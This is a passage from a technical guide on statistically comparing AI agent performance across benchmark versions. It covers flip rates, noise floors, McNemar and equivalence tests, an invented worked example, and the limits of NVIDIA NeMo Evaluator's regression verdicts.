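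Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time, which a user can learn to avoid, or on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as consistency. They agree that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, but current models are far from that. Their five runs on the original instructions and five paraphrases would also be enough to estimate excess flips.

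With only 26 tasks, a small change can move the ratio a lot. An agent at 32.1% accuracy solves about eight tasks, and losing two lowers its ratio to about 0.76. An agent at 83.1% that loses two falls only to 0.91. Because the score is capped at 1, lucky rounds can't offset unlucky ones, so even a perfectly robust agent will average slightly less than 1.

### Why flip rates do not rank agents fairly

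An agent that fails every task in both rounds never flips, so it ties for first place in a ranking by flip rate. This is a floor effect, because the agent has no successes to lose. An agent that solves 90 of 100 tasks can lose up to 90, while one that solves ten can lose only ten. The stronger agent also faces a ceiling effect, because it has only ten tasks left to gain. As shown earlier, an agent's accuracies in the two rounds also limit its total flip rate.

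GPT-4.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, illustrate the floor. Its instability was only 1.0%, but it originally answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly. Even if all of those answers had become wrong, the average fall in the worst tenth could not have exceeded 38 points. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading its low scores on these measures as robustness.

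A model can become less stable by the same measures even as its accuracy improves. Zhang and colleagues compared the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its accuracy on MMLU, an older exam benchmark, rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The assistant may be more fragile, or its degradation may be larger only because it had more right answers that could turn wrong.

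Ratios do not remove the problem entirely. On the cleaned airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports 20.5% accuracy and a robustness score of 0.98, while its *GPT-5.2* page reports 60.3% and 0.92. Claude 3 Haiku solved about five of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 about sixteen. The five were probably among the easiest, where a paraphrase is least likely to matter, so Claude 3 Haiku's higher robustness score is not a good reason for an airline to choose it.

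The closest study of how flips relate to accuracy, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), tested 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The models answered each question several times, with the options reordered so that each appeared once in every position. A question counted as flipped if the model's chosen option ever changed. Across the combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, so higher accuracy almost always went with a lower flip rate.

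Part of this correlation is arithmetic. With N questions, K options and K orderings, an accuracy of A leaves NK(1 − A) wrong answers. A question that flips must be wrong at least once, so the number of flipped questions cannot exceed the number of wrong answers. Dividing by N gives

flip rate ≤ K(1 − A)

With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of the questions can flip. With two options, the limit is 2(1 − A), the same limit derived earlier for two rounds with equal accuracy.

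But the limit does not fully explain the correlation, which was still −0.88 on four-option questions when accuracy was 75% or lower, where the limit has no effect. Ok and colleagues found that models tended to flip when their two leading options were almost tied. When one question that flipped was compared with one that did not, the flipped question was the one closer to a tie about 85% of the time. More accurate models probably have fewer near-ties. The researchers do not claim that uncertainty causes the flips, since they did not experimentally vary it.

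The correlation of −0.95 should not carry over directly to agents. A weak model taking a multiple-choice test hesitates and often switches between wrong options, which is a flip in Ok and colleagues' count but WW in the two-by-two table. A weak agent facing a hard coding task fails every time. For agents, the flip rate is therefore likely to be highest at middling accuracy. The noise floor also peaks at 50% accuracy, where it is at most 50%, compared with at most 18% at 10% or 90% accuracy. Ranking agents by flip rate, lowest first, can then put the best and worst agents together at the top.

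### Fairer comparisons

One remedy is to count losses only among tasks the agent solved reliably on the old version, for example in five runs out of five. This excludes tasks the agent cannot solve and most of those it passed by luck. Some luck remains, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving a task passes all five runs about a third of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose the tasks with one set of runs and measure losses with fresh runs on both versions, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their worst questions.

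The larger problem is that each agent selects its own tasks. Suppose a strong agent reliably solves 80 tasks and a weak one reliably solves the 40 easiest of them. After adjusting for chance, their losses are:

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easier tasks | 2 lost (5%) | 4 lost (10%) |
| 40 harder tasks | 10 lost (25%) | None solved reliably |
| All reliably solved tasks | 12 of 80 lost (15%) | 4 of 40 lost (10%) |

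The weak agent has the lower overall loss rate, although it lost twice as many of the tasks that both agents could do. Comparing the agents only on the 40 shared tasks gives a fairer ranking, but it excludes half of the strong agent's successes, including the ones most likely to turn into failures. Adding an even weaker agent shrinks the shared set further, so comparing agents two at a time is better than using one set of tasks that all of them solve.

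Another approach is to compare agents with similar accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by only one point without gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used one set of trials to choose the worst questions and another to measure the fall in accuracy, which was 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals do not overlap, so GPT-5.4 was less stable in this test, and a difference in accuracy without gibberish cannot be the reason.

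Matching agents by their accuracy in a single round would be less safe because of regression to the mean. If two agents with true accuracies of 55% and 65% both happen to score 60% in the first round, they will on average score 55% and 65% in the second, which would look as if the new version had harmed one and helped the other. The evaluator can avoid this by using separate runs to match the agents. Few agents will match closely, though, and lowering the stronger agent's accuracy by giving it less time would change the agent being tested.

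Excess flips account for differences in consistency between agents. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models 535 questions from MMLU, and compared repeats that kept the answer options in the same order with repeats that reordered them.

| Model | Answers changed, same order | Answers changed, new order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | +0.5 points |
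| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | +4.2 points |

GPT-6 Luna changed 13 times as many answers as GPT-6.1 Sol when the order of the options changed, but most of those changes would have occurred even if the order had stayed the same. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers than expected by chance. Ignoring chance would have made option order seem far more important than it was.

Excess flips still depend on which tasks the benchmark contains. If half the tasks are too hard for an agent, they add no excess flips, and an excess of 20 points on the other half becomes 10 points overall. Adding more tasks this hard would make the agent look even steadier. Dropping every task that an agent always fails would fix this, but it would leave each agent with a different set of tasks and bring back the selection problem in the table above.

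The best single comparison for choosing between two agents is their loss rate on tasks that both solve reliably, measured against a rerun of the old version. For someone who already relies on one agent, the first figure to check is its loss rate on the tasks they give it, even if no other agent can do them.

### Changes within RR and WW

Two agents can have identical counts and still behave differently, because RR and WW contain changes that are not flips. In WW, an agent may replace one wrong answer with another, which can matter a great deal to the user. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a database agent that returns results in the wrong order, which is a nuisance, with one that deletes records. If an agent made the first error in round 1 and the second in round 2, the table would record a single WW.

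Suppose an agent has counts of 50, 5, 5 and 40, and gives a different wrong answer on 15 of the 40 tasks in WW. Its flip rate is 10%, but its answer changed on 25% of the tasks. An evaluator can record this by dividing WW into repeated and changed failures, which is easy for short answers but takes some judgement for code.

A lower rate of changed answers is not always an improvement. Ok and colleagues tested a method that asks a question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and combines the two sets of probabilities. It made answers much more stable and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But much of the added stability came from models settling on a wrong answer, as the share of questions on which they gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

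In RR, the agent may reach the same result by a different route. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the customer volunteered a booking number. The final database is right, so the run passes. If the agent had made the check in round 1 and skipped it in round 2, the task would stay in RR even though the agent had become less safe.

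Their leaderboard measures how much an agent's route varies between repeated runs. On Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, the most accurate agent, at 83.1%, scores 0.88 for using the same mix of actions and 0.79 for taking them in the same order. The second score means that turning one run's list of actions into another's takes edits equal to about a fifth of the longer list. Some variation is harmless and may help an agent get around obstacles. As with flips, the evaluator should therefore compare the change in route between versions with the variation between repeated runs on the same version.

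*AgentDiff* looks for changes that right-or-wrong scores miss. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared each answer with the agent's own earlier answer instead of the answer key. In terms of the four counts, their inconsistency rate is

inconsistency rate = (RW + WR + changed answers within WW) / N

They tested ten models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that combine several documents. Each model worked in two ways. In the first, it wrote out its reasoning before answering, which is closer to ordinary question answering than to an agent's work. In the second, it alternated between reasoning and actions. Eight further configurations used other models to produce the rewrites, bringing the total to 68 combinations, each with 20 to 50 questions.

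Each question had five rewrites, all meant to leave the correct answer the same. Two, which Zhang and Guo call meaning-bearing, changed the wording by paraphrasing the whole question or replacing words with synonyms. The other three changed the presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. Because a paraphrase changes more of the text than a new layout does, the researchers sorted the rewrites into ten bands by how much of the text had changed and took equal numbers of both kinds from each band.

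After this matching, meaning-bearing rewrites changed answers 19.69 percentage points more often than presentation changes did, and the gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. The gap was still 11.10 points after Zhang and Guo removed the Qwen models. Three other measures of edit size gave gaps between 18.9 and 20.9 points.

The direction of this result is plausible, and it agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that paraphrases cause models more trouble than changed formats do. The size is much less certain. On a new model that Zhang and Guo had kept out of the main analysis, the gap was only 1.08 points in the group where they expected it to be largest. When a second judge model reassessed a sample of the decisions, it agreed moderately with the first (kappa = 0.50), and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. Zhang and Guo also report that only 14 of a subset of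 28 original combinations had a positive gap, which is hard to reconcile with 64 out of 68.

Zhang and Guo then compared the agents' steps in 1,800 runs of the new model. Meaning-bearing rewrites usually left the first action unchanged, but from the second step the reasoning drifted further from the original than after presentation changes. Similarity between matching steps was 5.6 points lower at the second step and 9.3 points lower at the third. An evaluator who compares only first actions would miss this drift. In the main set of models, however, the drift lasted clearly longer only on school mathematics, so the pattern may not be general.

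### When the answer should change

A flip after a rewrite may be correct if the rewrite changed the meaning. Suppose a supplier gives a discount on orders of "at least 50" chairs, and a paraphrase turns this into "more than 50". The right price for exactly 50 chairs is now higher. If the evaluator keeps the old answer key, an agent that notices the new wording and changes its answer will be counted as going from right to wrong, while an agent that overlooks it will get an RR and appear more robust.

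This could account for part of the gap in *AgentDiff*. A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, wrote most of the paraphrases and synonyms, and a slightly larger model judged whether the reworded questions still had the same answer. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes and checked that numbers, units and question words were preserved. The model's rewording is more likely to change a question's meaning by accident. If the judge missed some of these changes, the agents' changed answers to those questions were not mistakes.

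Comparing each answer only with the agent's earlier one treats every change alike. An agent that corrects a mistake after a paraphrase counts as inconsistent, just like one that abandons a right answer. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator also needs the answer key. If a language model rewrote the questions, people should solve a sample of the new ones without seeing the old answers. Where their answers differ from the key, the rewritten question belongs in a separate table with a new key.

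That separate table can be useful because an agent could get a perfect flip rate on harmless rewrites by ignoring the details of the instruction. Adding rewrites that change the correct answer would expose such an agent, since it would keep giving the old answer.

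## A complete example, from run records to a written result

The following example uses invented data. An evaluator wants to know whether an agent does as well on version 2 of an office-work benchmark as on version 1. Version 1 has 104 tasks, version 2 has 103, and 100 appear in both. The maintainers only reworded the instructions in 80 of these, so those tasks are comparable across versions. In the other 20, they repaired faulty requirements or graders.

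Before running anything, the evaluator chooses a two-sided exact McNemar test and an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points, and decides to analyse the comparable tasks separately. The agent attempts each comparable task five times on each version, and every other task once on each version that contains it. The evaluator uses the first run on each version to fill the two-by-two table, and the extra runs to see how often results flip by chance.

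### From records to counts

Each run leaves one record. Five of them might look like this:

| Task | Version | Run | Result | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | Right | Agent finished |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | Wrong | Agent finished |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | Wrong | Time limit |
| 42 | 2 | 1 | Right | Agent finished |
| 58 | 2 | 1 | None | Server fault |

Task 17 is a loss and task 42 is a gain. The timeout counts, because the agent had the agreed time and the grader found its work incomplete. The evaluator repeats the run on task 58, and two others that ended in server faults. After that, every run has a grade, and the counts are:

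| | RR | RW | WR | WW | N | Version 1 | Version 2 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable tasks | 44 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 80 | 67.5% | 62.5% | −5 points |
| Repaired tasks | 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 20 | 40% | 75% | +35 points |
| All matched tasks | 50 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 100 | 62% | 65% | +3 points |

Overall accuracy rises because the agent solved seven more of the repaired tasks and only four fewer of the comparable ones. Fairer graders could explain much of the rise on the repaired tasks. Where only the grader changed, the evaluator could check this by regrading the saved version 1 runs with the new grader.

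### Testing the comparable tasks

With 10 losses and 6 gains, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.45. The net change is −5 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +5. This test would detect a real change of 14 points 80% of the time, but a real drop of 10 points only about half the time.

Using all five runs gives a more precise estimate. The agent succeeded in 264 of 400 runs on version 1 and 250 of 400 on version 2, a change of −3.5 points. Treating each task's average as one observation gives an interval from about −10 to +3, and the smallest detectable change falls to about 9 points.

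Before its main runs, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) fixed a useful rule for reading such results. It reports an effect only if the 95% interval excludes zero and the exact McNemar test remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It reports equivalence only if the 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. The invented agent's results meet neither standard. Its 90% interval runs from −13 to +3 points using the first runs, and from −9 to +2 using all five.

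If true accuracy had not changed, the evaluator would need about 685 comparable tasks to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence with one run per version, or about 275 with five runs per version.

### Allowing for chance flips

Two runs on version 1 disagree on 14% of the comparable tasks on average, and two runs on version 2 disagree on 16%. A run on version 1 and a run on version 2 disagree on 20%, which is 5 points more than the 15% average within versions. Most of the flips between versions would therefore probably have happened without any rewording. The agent lost 10 of the 54 tasks it first solved, but it would have lost about 6 in an identical rerun of version 1.

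An excess of 5 points is a mean squared shift of 0.05 in success probability, or a root-mean-square shift of about 0.22. An agent that went from always solving four of the 80 tasks to never solving them would show an excess this large, even if nothing else changed.

The evaluator also needs a separate interval for the excess, which can be computed by resampling tasks. This interval could easily be wide. If the whole excess came from four tasks, most resamples would include those tasks between one and eight times in total, which alone would give the excess a range of about 1 to 10 points. Chance flips on the other tasks would widen that range, perhaps enough to include zero. Until the evaluator has the interval, the excess is a reason to read the transcripts of the tasks that shifted most, but it doesn't establish that rewording affected the agent.

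### What the evaluator can write

These numbers permit a conclusion like this:

> On 80 comparable tasks, the agent solved 54 on version 1 and 50 on version 2, a change of −5 points (95% interval −15 to +5). We cannot tell whether its accuracy fell, and a large drop remains possible. Results differed on 20% of tasks between versions and on 15% between repeated runs of the same version, so rewording may have affected some tasks. Accuracy on 20 repaired tasks rose from 40% to 75%, but changes to the benchmark may explain the rise.

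The agent's score rose from 62% to 65%, but the whole rise came from tasks whose requirements or grading had changed, so it isn't evidence that the agent improved.

The drop was not significant, but this is poor support for claiming that the agent is robust to rewording, because the test misses a 10-point drop half the time.

### A compact reporting table

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) proposes a five-line standard for comparing two similar models. Under it, researchers state a margin in advance, run a paired equivalence test at that margin, report the flip rate beside the net change, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the individual results.

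Singh's example compares two 4-bit compressions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, with results averaged over five random seeds. An ordinary report would give only the two accuracies, 74.28% and 73.70%. The fuller report adds that the model got 9.12% of the problems right under the first method but wrong under the second, and 8.54% wrong under the first but right under the second. It also states that 1,000 problems are too few to establish that the two accuracies are within 2 percentage points of each other.

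Singh's figure of 2,730 problems for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is too low. Two one-sided tests must both succeed, but the formula includes the chance of failure for only one of them. With 2,730 problems the chance of showing equivalence is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 3,780.

The fuller report uses the same runs as the ordinary one, so meeting the standard takes little extra work. Yet Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin declared in advance or with released results for individual tasks.

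A comparison of benchmark versions also needs repeated runs and a separate account of the repaired tasks. For the invented agent, a compact table could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark versions | 1 and 2, with the same model snapshot, harness and limits |
| Matched tasks | 100: 80 comparable and 20 repaired |
| Excluded tasks | 4 only in version 1 (agent solved 1), 3 only in version 2 (agent solved 2) |
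| Runs per task on each version | 5 for comparable tasks, 1 for repaired tasks |
| Runs repeated after server faults | 3 |
| RR, RW, WR, WW: comparable tasks | 44, 10, 6, 20 |
| RR, RW, WR, WW: repaired tasks | 6, 2, 9, 3 |
| Comparable tasks, first runs | 67.5% → 62.5%; −5 points (95% interval −15 to +5); p = 0.45 |
| Comparable tasks, all five runs | 66% → 62.5%; −3.5 points (95% interval −10 to +3) |
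| Equivalence within 5 points | Not shown |
| Smallest detectable change | 14 points with first runs, 9 points with all five |
| Noise floor | 14% on version 1, 16% on version 2 |
| Excess flips | 5 points; interval still to be computed |
| Repaired tasks | 40% → 75%; +35 points (95% interval about +6 to +64) |

### Automating the comparison with NeMo Evaluator

NeMo Evaluator, open-source software from the chip company NVIDIA, automates part of this work. Chlebus (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, shows that it can also run agent benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, a tutorial, explains its comparison command, which takes the results of a baseline and a candidate and then:

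1. pairs them by task number and repeat number
2. counts the losses and gains, and on request lists every flipped task with the expected answer and both responses
3. runs McNemar's exact test and reports the size of the change with an interval
4. gives one of four verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PASS | "No evidence of a meaningful regression" |
| WARN | A statistically significant change, but smaller than the allowed drop |
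| BLOCK | A significant drop larger than the allowed one |
| INCONCLUSIVE | Too little paired data to detect a drop of the allowed size |

The default allowed drop is 5 points, but the 80 comparable tasks can reliably reveal only a drop of 14 points or more. The verdict should therefore be INCONCLUSIVE, which is more informative than "not significant".

However, the tutorial's sample-size guide seems to have a mislabeled column. It lists the smallest detectable effect by the number of flips and gives about 22% for 16 flips on a 164-task benchmark, while the standard formula gives about 7 percentage points. The listed figures match the formula if the column instead gives the number of tasks and 10% of them flip.

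#### Steps left to the evaluator

NVIDIA designed the command for comparing two models on the same benchmark, so an evaluator who compares two versions of a benchmark has to match the tasks first. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* specifies that a task must have the same number in both sets of results. If the maintainers delete task 12 and renumber the rest, the software will pair every later task with the wrong one.

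The evaluator also has to decide which tasks are comparable, and it is better to compare those 80 tasks on their own. An optional category label could mark the repaired tasks so that the software breaks down the flips by category, but a comparison of all 100 matched tasks would still start from the 3-point rise.

The software runs each task once by default, as NVIDIA's *API Reference* shows, although Chlebus lists single runs on benchmarks with random variation among bad practices. For repeated runs, the tutorial describes pairing by repeat number, while the format guide describes averaging the runs for each task. Pairing would turn the 80 tasks into 400 pairs, and treating those pairs as independent would make the p-value too small.

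Averaging could cause a different problem, because any score above zero counts as right by default. A task the agent solved in one run out of five would average 0.2 and could count as right. The evaluator should check how the installed version handles repeats, or give it one run per task and analyse the rest separately.

The evaluator can use the command to estimate the noise floor by entering two rounds on the same version, one as baseline and the other as candidate. The share of tasks that flip is the estimate. The command does not subtract chance flips, so calculating the excess flips and their interval takes a separate script.

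The software also cannot guarantee that both sets of runs had the same chances to answer each question. Chlebus describes a test of reasoning over long documents that NVIDIA ran as a chain of jobs on a shared cluster. When a job ran out of time, the next one retried the unfinished questions, so slow questions got two or three attempts and quick ones only one. Two evaluations of the same model then produced different scores. If one had been the baseline and the other the candidate, the effect of the extra attempts would have looked like a difference between models.

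For automated checks of new code, NVIDIA's *CI Regression Gate* suggests 100 tasks with two runs each and an allowed drop of 5 points. This sample is too small to detect a 5-point drop reliably. Even if only 10% of results flip, all of them by chance, the smallest detectable change is about 6 points. According to the guide, the significance test, interval and power analysis require an optional statistics package, so the evaluator should check that it is installed.

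#### Why PASS is not a finding of robustness

A PASS means that the test found no meaningful drop in accuracy. Singh stresses that this is not evidence of equivalence. The INCONCLUSIVE verdict keeps the smallest samples from passing, but a model can still pass when the interval includes drops larger than the one allowed. Kübler and colleagues, whose method the tutorial follows, also warn that a model that barely passes may be slightly worse than the original.

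A larger benchmark would not solve the problem, because McNemar's test cannot detect losses that are cancelled out by gains. On 2,000 comparable tasks, the brittle agent described earlier should still get a PASS, even though it would fail a third of the tasks it had previously solved.

NeMo Evaluator has a second command, for deciding whether to release a model, in which PASS has a different meaning. According to NVIDIA's *Implementing Quality Gates*, a benchmark passes if it has at least ten paired results and the observed drop is within the allowed limit. With a limit of 6 points, the 80 comparable tasks would pass, even though their interval includes a drop of almost 15 points.
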